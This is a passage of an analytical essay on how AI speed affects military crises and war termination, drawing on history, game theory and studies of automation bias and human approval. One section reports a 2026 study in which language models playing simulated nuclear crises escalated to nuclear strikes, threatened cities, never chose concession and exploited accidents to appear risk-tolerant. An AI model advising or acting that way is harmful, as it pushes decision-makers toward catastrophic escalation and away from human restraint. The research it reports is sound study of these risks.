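AI gives A's leaders ten more minutes here, but it may also remove people who could have noticed a mistake. If three people in succession each have an independent 30% chance of missing a mistake, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. If one program replaces them and is as fallible as any one of them, the mistake gets through 30% of the time. Software can also add checks, for example by comparing radar tracks with satellite images and airline timetables in seconds, but this helps only if the checks don't share the same flaw.

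The leaders get their extra ten minutes only if their forces wait for a decision. An air-defence commander who has a target and a recommended response after three minutes may want to fire immediately. Time to reconsider can change the decision. After American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, most of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike. Six days later he announced a naval blockade instead.

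Signalling is the hardest step to speed up, because B's government has to receive A's message, believe it and agree on a reply. A's software does not make B's cabinet meet sooner. United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (2026) argues that the usual opportunities for diplomacy disappear as the time between a machine's forecast and its action approaches zero.

### A false alarm in 1983

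On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, Oko, reported that five American intercontinental missiles were on their way. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a siren sounded, a large red screen flashed "launch", and the system gave its warning the "highest" level of confidence. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a "funny feeling" and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He told his superiors, correctly, that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

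Petrov used knowledge the system lacked, reasoning that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. If he had passed on the alarm, his superiors would still have had to believe it and order a launch, so nobody can say his hunch alone prevented a nuclear war. But at the interpretation step, he did stop an error that the system had reported with high confidence. Interpretation is one of the steps that faster software would take over.

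Better software would reduce false alarms, but most alarms would probably still be false because real attacks are so rare. If the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000, then an alarm signals a real attack about 1% of the time. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, the share of alarms that are real rises only to about 9%.

The operators hear an alarm about once every 25 years instead of once every three, so they may be more likely to believe each one. If they used to pass on 5% of false alarms and now pass on 50%, about as many false warnings reach the leaders as before.

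AI early warning would also be hard to test. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, since there is no large record of real ones, and that an enemy might find ways to deceive it. Even ordinary military software can fail in conditions nobody thought to test. Horowitz and colleagues recount that in 2007 a software fault made eight American F-22 fighters lose their navigation systems when they crossed the international date line.

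### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The crews had the final say on firing both times, but they trusted automated radar systems that had misidentified the aircraft. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question", according to Horowitz and colleagues.

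*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice when identifying aircraft. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

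People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this is because people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while people who know a lot also know its limits.

Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The figures therefore measure willingness to follow the machine more directly than bias. Participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn reply that fairly junior personnel do this kind of task in real forces, and they see no reason to expect the public to do it differently. Patriot crews, however, had months of training with their equipment and worked in an organisation that encouraged them to trust it.

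The experiment provides less evidence about time pressure. Participants followed AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds gave them both less time and a worse picture, and always came last.

If this pattern reflects cause and effect, training may be a problem as a remedy, because a short introductory course could move a sceptical officer into the group that defers to AI most. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to learn about AI, so people with different backgrounds may have differed in other ways.

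A hurried crew can also make mistakes when its computer is correct. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down an Iranian airliner seven minutes after take-off and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

Horowitz connects such errors to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slow, deliberate reasoning, since speed pushes people towards intuition. Software that flagged the contradiction might have saved the airliner. Teaching crews to doubt their machines would have helped the Patriot operators but not the crew of the *Vincennes*, who needed to trust their computer more.

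### Two automated forces

Two automated forces could escalate even if both worked as designed. Writers on military AI call this a flash war. In United Nations University's example, side A's software estimates a 70% chance that side B will attack and moves A's forces into a defensive posture. B's software classifies the movement as a sign that A will attack, and responds. A's software then counts B's response as confirmation of its forecast.

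Whether such a loop grows depends on how strongly each side responds. If each response is 10% smaller than the one before, the 24th response after the first is only 8% as large as the first, and the crisis fades. If each is 10% larger, the 24th is about ten times as large. Responding faster doesn't change this pattern, but it leaves leaders less time to intervene. If each response takes a day, they have more than three weeks before the 24th. If each takes a second, they have less than half a minute.

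The name comes from the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010. An automated program began selling $4.1 billion of share-index futures without regard to price. High-speed trading programs bought many of them, then rapidly traded them back and forth. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, before recovering most of the loss within the hour. A five-second automatic halt in futures trading helped stop the slide.

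Nobody can halt two rival armies at once the way an exchange can halt everyone's trading programs, or cancel a missile strike the way exchanges cancelled thousands of the day's most extreme trades. The software of two rival forces may also interact for the first time in a crisis, whereas trading programs interact every day.

In other ways, wars are harder to start by accident than market crashes. Drones and missiles take time to travel, and they run out. Two swarms could destroy each other within a minute, and both governments could still treat the clash as a malfunction. A brief automated clash is therefore much more plausible than a flash war. The danger of war is greatest if the clash destroys something vital to a government, such as its warning radars, or if computers attack other computers, since nothing then has to travel.

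The Washington defence think tank CNAS (2021) noted that Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity" for something like hyperwar. It warned that people might lose control of escalation if armies hand control to machines to keep up.

A wargame run by the RAND Corporation gives this worry some support. Human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reports that the speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to show resolve. Giving systems more autonomy as a signal is risky because it removes human checks when the crisis is worst.

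One game cannot show how often this would happen, and its designers had to guess how future machines would behave. Wong and colleagues recommended testing more scenarios and studying past cases in which autonomous systems attacked friendly forces or civilians by mistake.

### Language models with and without a deadline

AI can now simulate national leaders as well as their weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play out 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Newer models have since surpassed all three.

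The players chose from 30 options described in words. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, with 450 for a limited nuclear strike on a military target. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won. The table's win counts exclude the three games in which a model played against itself.

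| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in games with a deadline, while the other two models barely changed on average. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of those without one. In one game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12, and its assessment was that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened nuclear strikes on Claude's cities and won.

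All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini deliberately chose one. The other two happened when the simulation's random accidents pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the top of the scale.

Payne describes no limit on how long the models could think, so his results do not show that time pressure makes AI reckless. The models went through the same stages of written reasoning with or without a deadline. The deadline changed the reward for escalating, because a player that was behind on the last turn was certain to lose if it held back, and its opponent would have no later turn in which to retaliate. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". The scoring also gave territory to whichever side escalated further, so a final gamble was sensible play.

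A fixed last turn can show how a model behaves when waiting means losing. Real leaders sometimes face similar deadlines, such as when an ultimatum is about to expire or an army cannot stay mobilised, but their enemies can usually still retaliate the next day. To study the effect of having less time to think, researchers would have to keep the scenario and the last turn the same and vary only how long the players could deliberate.

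The games with deadlines also had different storylines, as Payne acknowledges. In one, the players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. Half of the games with deadlines ended more than two turns early, so these storylines may explain some of the aggression.

GPT-5.2 also faced easier opponents in the games with deadlines. Five of those eight games were against Gemini, the weakest player overall, while three of its four games without deadlines were against Claude, the strongest. The difference in opponents does not fully explain its improvement, because it lost all three games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with one. If its six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, it would have lost all four games without a deadline only about 3% of the time. GPT-5.2 probably responded to something in the deadline scenarios, but these games cannot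 show how much of that response was due to the deadline itself.

The results matter most for the advice step of a crisis. A model that looks cautious in tests may give much less cautious advice when its user faces imminent defeat. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding, even when losing. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Some of this may reflect how the games reward escalation, but a leader under pressure would be unwise to assume that an AI adviser will suggest a way to back down.

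### How speed and machines could calm a crisis

But AI can also give leaders more time, as in the example of B's aircraft. Someone in Petrov's position could use that time to ask other radar stations whether they see the missiles, instead of relying on a feeling. This benefit depends on trust as well as speed, since, as Horowitz points out, people who distrust accurate software may ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm.

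Better surveillance can also correct exaggerated fears. Around 1960 many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs in 1961 helped show that it had only a few. AI that sorts such images quickly could reassure a government that its neighbour's troops are going home after an exercise. But the same images can also show the government where to strike, so the surveillance is less reassuring to the neighbour.

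States may also be less likely to retaliate for the loss of a machine than for the loss of a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump prepared air strikes but called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In wargames that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg published in 2022, security professionals responded with more restraint to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

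Governments may take more risks with drones for the same reason, and their rivals may shoot at drones more readily. Lin-Greenberg's players were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. If two incidents a year with crewed aircraft each have a 5% chance of leading to serious fighting, the expected number of such escalations is 0.1 a year. Ten drone incidents a year with a 1% chance each give the same total. Drones therefore make serious fighting less likely only if the number of incidents grows by a smaller factor than the risk of each one falls.

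### Human approval at machine tempo

The most popular safeguard is to require a person to approve every use of force. This becomes difficult when software produces decisions faster than people can check them. If a system recommends 120 targets an hour and each takes five minutes to check, ten officers are needed to keep up, while a single officer would have 30 seconds per target.

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, predict that officers who cannot keep up will improvise. They may approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without real scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. Each shortcut relieves the officer but can cause trouble for other people and machines that rely on the result. Officially, a person still controls every strike. Hill and Gerras conclude that human approval will almost certainly fail in high-intensity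 war, and that machines authorized to kill on their own are probably inevitable.

The Patriot shootdowns support the prediction that people will defer to machines, but human approval can still work where commanders control the pace. They can slow it when they pick their own targets, by setting their software to recommend fewer, but not when 50 missiles are attacking their ship.

Leaders have far fewer decisions to make in a crisis before a war than during the fighting. They have to decide whether to fire the first shot and whether to let a drone swarm fire without human approval. These decisions have the most influence on whether a war starts, and leaders often have minutes or hours to make them. Human approval is therefore most useful for preventing a war and least useful once missiles are in the air.

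### Pauses and smaller responses

United Nations University proposes adding "deliberate friction" to military AI, including limits on how quickly models can retrain without human oversight, records that investigators can audit, and human checks to prevent automatic escalation. A five-second trading halt helped stop the flash crash, so even a short pause can sometimes break a loop between machines.

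If only one army pauses, it may lose forces to the other. Pausing is less risky if those forces can survive an attack, which is another reason to disperse them and protect their communications. A government could also let its defences intercept incoming missiles automatically but require a delay before they fire at launchers across the border, since intercepting missiles over its own territory gives the enemy little new reason to escalate.

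Designers could also make every automatic response smaller than the action that provoked it, so that a spiral would fade without anyone intervening. This works only if the software measures the provocation correctly. If each side responds at 90% of what it perceives but overestimates the other's actions by 20%, each response is 8% larger than the last.

### Telling the other side that it was an accident

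When a machine fires by mistake, its owner needs to convince the other side that it was a mistake. Payne's simulation shows why this is hard. When an accident escalated a player's action, only that player was told. Some models treated this as an opportunity, reasoning that the opponent might now think them more willing to take risks. A government that had attacked deliberately would also have reason to call it an accident.

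Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Governments would notify each other about deployments and share information about their systems. Horowitz thinks the naval agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

Autonomy adds a further difficulty because outsiders cannot see whether a person or a program is controlling a drone. Governments may also hesitate to share safety methods that would make a rival's weapons more reliable. An apology would be more convincing if the country responsible also grounded the drones involved, since a government planning further attacks would be reluctant to ground them.

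The United States and China have taken some steps in this direction. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that commitment (2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

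An incident channel would be too slow to stop two swarms that destroy each other within seconds, but it could still help in the hours afterwards, when both governments have to decide whether the clash was an attack. It works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China refused the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

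The promise of human involvement is even weaker, because an officer who approves a target every 30 seconds would satisfy it. A stronger agreement would name the decisions a person must make, such as opening fire across a border or switching a swarm to automatic fire, and require enough time to check the evidence first. Neither country could easily verify the other's compliance, but each would have a reason to comply anyway, because its own machines could also start a war it did not want.

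## Why faster fighting may not end a war sooner

A war ends when one side can no longer fight or when both prefer a settlement to fighting on. AI speed can help destroy an army quickly, but whether it also brings a settlement closer depends on why the two sides are still fighting. Faster fighting could sooner resolve a disagreement about how the war will go, but it may make little difference if the two sides don't trust each other to keep a deal.

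### Fighting as a way of learning

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when both sides are too optimistic, and that fighting then supplies "the stinging ice of reality". In *Logics of War* (2013), the political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that a battle usually brings the two sides closer, even if the winner raises its demands, because the loser tends to be more surprised and so lowers its expectations by more than the winner raises its own.

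In 1859, for example, Austria fought France and Piedmont over northern Italy, and both sides expected to win quickly. Defeats convinced Austria that it could not humble Piedmont, and France stopped demanding Venetia because of the growing risk that Prussia would enter the war. After a few months, Austria gave up Lombardy and kept Venetia.

Filson and Werner (2007), in *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War*, built on their 2002 model of wartime bargaining, in which a state that is unsure of its enemy's strength makes an offer, fights if the enemy refuses, and then makes another offer based on the result. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, let both sides make offers. To settle, the two sides only have to agree roughly on how likely each outcome is, not on who will win.

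A calculation in the style of Slantchev's model shows how faster fighting could help end a war sooner. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and would win 60% of its battles against a weak enemy but only 40% against a strong one. Each victory then multiplies the odds that B is weak by 1.5, and each defeat divides them by 1.5. Once A has won six more battles than it has lost, the odds are about 11 to 1. If B is weak, A needs 30 battles on average to reach that lead, which takes a month at one battle a day and six days at five a day. B can then no longer gain by pretending to be strong.

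But A learns five times as much from five battles in a day as from one only if each is a separate test. If A wins all five because one surprise attack blinded B's radars, it learns little about how B will fight once B has repaired them. *Logics of War* predicts faster learning when fighting is intense, which supports the case for speed. But *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016), which draws on the timing of deaths in wars between states, argues that settlement becomes more likely after more extensive fighting, and that short spikes in intensity do not promote it. A faster war might reach the necessary amount of fighting sooner, but an intense first week would probably not be enough.

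The two sides also learn from how they negotiate. In Slantchev's model, they can learn more from offers and refusals than from battles, because luck affects battles, whereas a weak side would lose too much by repeatedly refusing good offers. Slantchev (2006) later corrected the paper's main result about how long the two sides delay, so the exact timing in the original is unreliable. Related models support the general principle.

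Making offers more often may not help either. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, modelled a government that fights rebels and can make offers in rapid succession. In their model, peace comes almost at once if the rebels are hiding only how much the war harms them, but the war can last for years if they are hiding how strong they are.

Faster fighting may not end a war sooner because accepting an offer can reveal weakness. Suppose the government makes an offer that only weak rebels would take. If they accept, the government learns that it offered too much and can go back to war for better terms. Weak rebels foresee this and refuse. The two sides may then fight for a long time without serious offers, until the fighting has revealed enough for the government to offer terms that even strong rebels would accept. *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (2011) also finds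 that rivals who can fight and bargain continuously stand firm instead of making growing concessions.

The more likely weak rebels were to collapse, the more the government learns from the rebels' survival. Suppose weak rebels have a 10% chance of collapsing each month, strong ones never collapse, and the government at first thinks the two equally likely. If the rebels survive a year, it should put the chance that they are strong at 78%. Hitting five times as many targets speeds up this learning only if it makes weak rebels collapse sooner, which it won't if the extra strikes hit empty buildings.

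### When both sides know their prospects

Learning more about an opponent can also make peace less likely. Powell points out that Britain fought Germany in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

Long civil wars are also hard to explain by ignorance, because each side knows the other well after some years of fighting. Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, attributes many of them to a commitment problem. A government weakened by war may offer a rebellious region self-rule, but the rebels expect the government to revoke it after recovering.

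Suppose A and B are at war, and B expects to end up with 25% of what is in dispute if it fights on. A offers 40% but could cut this to 10% once B has disarmed. B should accept only if it thinks A is more than 50% likely to keep its word. Faster strikes don't change that calculation unless they also worsen B's prospects. If they leave B expecting less than 10% from fighting, B will accept even a promise it expects A to break. Otherwise, speed may make a settlement harder to reach, because disarming is more dangerous when the enemy can resume a devastating attack within minutes.

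Preventive wars are especially hard to settle. Weisiger argues that a government fighting to stop a rival's rise needs an unusually large victory, because a modest one would leave the rival free to rise again. Such a government also takes bigger risks, so these wars can end in rapid conquest if the attack succeeds. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it feared a future Iraqi nuclear weapon, and it removed that fear by occupying the country.

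If a preventive attack fails, the victim may conclude that the attacker would break any peace agreement. Weisiger counts four wars between states since 1816 in which one side sincerely refused any negotiated end: the Paraguayan War of the 1860s, the Iran-Iraq War, and the European and Pacific wars of 1939–1945. He argues that the side that refused had been the target of a preventive attack. A fast first strike to preserve a lead in AI could therefore start a war that is unusually hard to end.

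### When speed does bring a quick end

Speed has the best chance of ending a war quickly when four conditions hold together:

- The attacker wants something limited, which it can take before the defender reacts.
- It can destroy the defending force before that force disperses.
- No outside power comes to the rescue.
- The losing government is able and willing to concede.

Prussia's war with Austria in 1866 lasted less than two months. Prussia won the decisive battle at Königgrätz on 3 July, but political conditions also favored an early peace. Prussia wanted to dominate Germany, not to conquer Austria. France and Russia stayed out of the war, and the Austrian emperor had the authority to make peace.

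The 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh is a more recent example. In *Obstructive Warfare* (2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, the retired US Army officer Amos Fox attributes Azerbaijan's success with drones partly to its opponents' mistakes. Armenian forces moved in dense groups along predictable routes, with poor tactics and too little air defence. Azerbaijani ground troops then took the key town of Shusha, Russia did not fight for Armenia, and the Armenian prime minister signed a ceasefire.

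A quick seizure of territory can fail if the defender refuses to concede or if other states intervene. Argentina took the Falkland Islands in a day in 1982, but Britain refused to concede and retook them ten weeks later. Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days in 1990. Saddam Hussein had expected Saudi Arabia to refuse to host American forces, but it let them in, and a coalition drove his army out of Kuwait the next year.

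AI could help an attacker reach its objective and destroy the defending force, but it does much less to keep outside powers out of the war or make the loser concede.

### How defenders slow a fast war

Speed matters most while targets are exposed. A hypothetical defender has 1,000 vehicles in the open and can hide 100 a day once the war begins. An attacker that destroys 100 a day would destroy 500 before the rest were hidden, and one that destroys 400 a day would destroy 800. If the defender had hidden 700 before the war, the slower attacker would destroy 150 and the faster one 240. The faster attacker therefore destroys 300 more vehicles than the slower one when the defender is unprepared, but only 90 more when it is prepared.

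Defenders also adapt during the war. In early 2022 Ukrainian drones and other forces destroyed Russian columns strung out along a few roads. By that summer the war was close to a stalemate. Jamming and air defences soon sidelined most of the large Turkish-made drones that had done well early on, so the first weeks were a poor guide to how the two armies would perform later.

Fox expects better sensors to push armies into trenches and cities. If AI makes it deadly to move in the open, soldiers will stay where aircraft and drones have trouble finding them, and attackers will have to clear them out street by street. This would make wars longer and kill more civilians.

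*With AI, We'll See Faster Fights, but Longer Wars* (Konaev, 2019) gives a political reason why faster fighting may not end a war sooner. Software that sorts drone footage and combines reports would let soldiers in a city find and engage the enemy faster. But robot scouts and driverless supply trucks would also reduce casualties among those soldiers, and leaders who lose few soldiers are under less pressure to end a war. Konaev's example is the American drone campaign against terrorists, which had continued for nearly two decades with public support.

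That campaign did Americans little harm, and its targets could rarely hit back at the United States. But in a war against another army, the side without robots would still suffer heavily and might give in sooner. Konaev's argument works best when the weaker side is determined enough to keep fighting despite its losses. Neither side then has much reason to stop, because the stronger side loses little by fighting a war that is vital to the weaker one.

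### Nobody left to surrender

Fast targeting also makes it easier to kill an enemy's leaders, who may be the only people able to end the war. Killing them might still help, because *Learning from the Battlefield* finds that new leaders with no political ties to whoever was in power at the start are more likely to end a war, especially in autocracies. But these leaders tend to come to power when the war is going badly, often because their own side wants a change. When a foreign missile kills a leader, a loyal deputy may take over instead, or several rivals may be left, each afraid of looking weak.

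In September 1870 the Prussians captured the French emperor, Napoleon III, and an entire army at Sedan. Two days later republicans in Paris proclaimed a new government, which refused to give up territory and fought on until late January. In August 1945, by contrast, Japan still had its emperor, and millions of its soldiers overseas laid down their arms when he ordered them to.

Attacks on headquarters create a similar problem, since a government that wants to stop fighting may be unable to reach its units in the field. Such attacks also don't reliably stop an army from functioning. Fox judges that Ukraine's precision strikes on Russian leaders and command posts did almost nothing to limit Russian operations.

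Even completely defeating a government may not end the fighting. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003 and then faced years of insurgency. Fearon found that civil wars that began with coups or popular revolutions had a median length of 2.1 years, compared with 9.0 years for other civil wars. A struggle for the capital can end abruptly once most people expect one side to win. Guerrillas in remote areas don't need the capital to survive, so an invader that captures it in days may still have to fight them for years.

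### Running out of weapons

A faster kill chain also uses up weapons faster. Suppose an attacker starts with 10,000 weapons, makes 20 more a day and uses one per strike. The table uses invented numbers to show how long the attacker can keep going.

| Weapons made a day | Strikes a day | Days until the stock runs out | Total strikes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 125 | 12,500 |
| 20 | 500 | about 21 | about 10,400 |
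| 200 | 500 | about 33 | about 16,700 |
| 420 | 500 | 125 | 62,500 |

At 500 strikes a day, the attacker makes slightly fewer strikes before its stock runs out than it would at 100 a day, because its factories have less time to add to the stock. The faster pace is still worthwhile if it ends the war within the first three weeks. If it doesn't, the attacker can then make only 20 strikes a day against an enemy that has learned to hide. A defender who can estimate the attacker's stock also has a reason to hold out until it is gone.

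The United States began to face this problem in its war with Iran. The Payne Institute for Public Policy estimated that American forces used over 6,000 munitions in the first 16 days and, at that rate, would exhaust their stocks of three important types within a month (Cronkite News, 2026). Ynetnews reported that they fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, almost five times the number due for delivery in 2026. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that restoring the stocks of Tomahawks and of Patriot and THAAD interceptors would take three years or more.

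These shortages did not force the United States to stop. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* judged that enough munitions remained for any plausible course of the war, and that the greater danger was to American readiness for a war with China. AI targeting also accounts for only part of the munitions used, because the number of interceptors a country fires depends mostly on how many missiles and drones the enemy launches. The stock of Patriot interceptors fell below 1,000 when fighting resumed after a ceasefire, according to CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*.

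### Whether more capable AI would remove these limits

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) draws on the study of war to argue that even artificial general intelligence would bring smaller military advantages than many people expect.

Faster fighting may not end a war sooner, partly because enemies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect planner would sometimes lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a gamble. If the French and British had realised sooner that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes, they could have cut off the German army. An AI planner might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

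Armies concentrate their attacks on whatever gives the enemy an advantage, so an army that relied on AI would have to keep replacing its drones and sensors, and could fight only as fast as new ones arrived. Even a battlefield victory might not produce the political result the winner wanted. Weisiger points out that the United States did not fail in Afghanistan and Iraq for lack of military strength. He adds that people might resist an occupier more stubbornly if they suspected that every conciliatory message was AI propaganda.

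Weisiger also expected military AI to have blind spots that enemies could exploit, because AI in 2025 made basic reasoning errors. AI has improved a great deal since then, which weakens this point, but the points about supplies and politics don't depend on it.

Another objection to these arguments is that AI capable enough to transform battles could also speed up production, adaptation and occupation. If so, it would be a mistake to assume that today's factories would supply superhuman armies.

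In the table, making ten times as many weapons extends the fast campaign only from 21 days to 33, and sustaining it for 125 days takes 21 times as many. The Pentagon has asked for roughly $70 billion for munitions in the 2027 fiscal year, nearly three times the current level, according to Fox News. AI could help by designing cheaper weapons and running factories more efficiently, but the factories would still need machine tools, explosives and rocket motors. The objection is therefore stronger for a country that builds up huge stocks of cheap drones over years of peace than for one that hopes to expand production after the war begins.

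Faster adaptation helps a side only when it outpaces the other side's. Suppose a defender takes 30 days to counter each new tactic, and the attacker then takes 30 days to invent another. The attacker has an advantage half the time. If AI cuts the attacker's 30 days to five, the attacker has an advantage 86% of the time. If AI also cuts the defender's time to five days, the attacker's share falls back to half.

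The objection may be most serious in the case of occupation. AI could monitor phones and cameras, identify the organisers of a resistance and direct robots that patrol without risking soldiers' lives. This would be of limited use to an occupier that wants to install a friendly government and leave, because people would need to obey that government after the machines had gone. But a conqueror willing to keep a population under permanent surveillance would not need its consent. AI might then end the fighting quickly but leave the defeated population suffering for decades.

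## Wars that were expected to be short

Historians use the term "short-war illusion" for the mistaken expectation, before a war, that one side will win quickly. In the Brookings essay, Michael O'Hanlon argues that wars often begin when an aggressor develops a theory of rapid, fairly easy victory, often based partly on technology its enemy has not yet matched. He thinks AI could easily inspire such theories. It speeds up fighting and attacks on command systems, so it might seem to offer a quick way to remove the enemy's leaders.

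O'Hanlon supports this with a list of wars that went wrong. He acknowledges that quick victories sometimes happen and that some leaders will fight whatever the consequences. Testing the argument requires asking whether the leaders in these wars expected a short war, whether technology led them to expect one, and whether they would have stayed at peace without that expectation. Historians have debated these questions most about the First World War.

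### July 1914

Germany had France to its west and France's ally Russia to its east. Railways had greatly shortened mobilisation, the process of calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the German General Staff, hoped to use this speed to fight one enemy at a time.

In December 1905 Alfred von Schlieffen proposed sending most of the German army through Belgium and the Netherlands, around the French border fortresses. This force would destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilisation began, then turn east against Russia. The plan gave a destination for every day of the advance, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, but nobody worked out the war in the east.

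Schlieffen wanted a short war because he thought Germany could not afford a long one. He rejected a strategy of attrition because "maintaining millions requires billions" (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, *The Schlieffen Plan*, 2014). His plan suited the conditions of 1905, when Russia was weak after losing to Japan. From about 1910 Russia could mobilise faster, and the General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest, Germany would have little chance of winning.

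Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, kept the basic idea but dropped the invasion of the Netherlands, so that Germany could still import goods through it during a blockade. His armies then had to squeeze past the Belgian fortress city of Liège and capture its railway tunnels and bridges intact, which required a surprise attack at the very start of the war. In 1913 Moltke also cancelled the alternative plan for deploying mainly against Russia, so Germany could no longer fight Russia without first attacking France.

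On 28 June 1914 an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. A month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and Russia prepared to support the Serbs. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) collects generals' warnings against delay from that time. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, told the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Moltke urged the Austrians to mobilise because "every hour of delay makes the situation worse".

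The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, hoped to mobilise in secret. Russia ordered general mobilisation at 6 p.m. on 30 July, but the next morning the German ambassador startled officials at the foreign ministry by bringing in one of the red posters that announced it. Berlin had reliable confirmation before noon and ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m. Van Evera estimates that governments detected most secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two, so no country could gain more than two to four days by moving first.

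Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later. On 4 August it invaded Belgium, and Britain entered the war.

Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who argued that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen. An episode on 1 August fits his argument well. A misleading telegram from London suggested that France might stay out of the war, and the Kaiser told Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

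Modern planning software might have given the Kaiser that option, since it could work out new train schedules in hours. But the governments had also made little effort in the previous weeks to find a way out. The historian Marc Trachtenberg called it "astonishing" how little attention anyone paid to possible settlement terms, according to a forum published by H-Diplo/ISSF.

The German offensive failed at the Marne in September, about six weeks into the war. Railways helped the defenders too. German soldiers had marched more than 20 kilometres a day for weeks and were far ahead of their working railway lines, while Joffre moved troops by train to the threatened flank near Paris. By mid-September, all the great powers' opening offensives on the continent had failed, as *Dreams and Nightmares* (1999) recounts. The war lasted more than four years and killed about ten million soldiers.

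Many officers had misjudged what faster weapons would do. Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, claimed to prove mathematically that better firearms help the attacker. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000. If everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and if everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more.

But the attackers fire twice as many bullets in both cases, and Foch left out that they would be walking in the open towards men in trenches. People make a similar mistake today if they count only the extra targets that AI lets attackers hit.

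### Illusion or gamble

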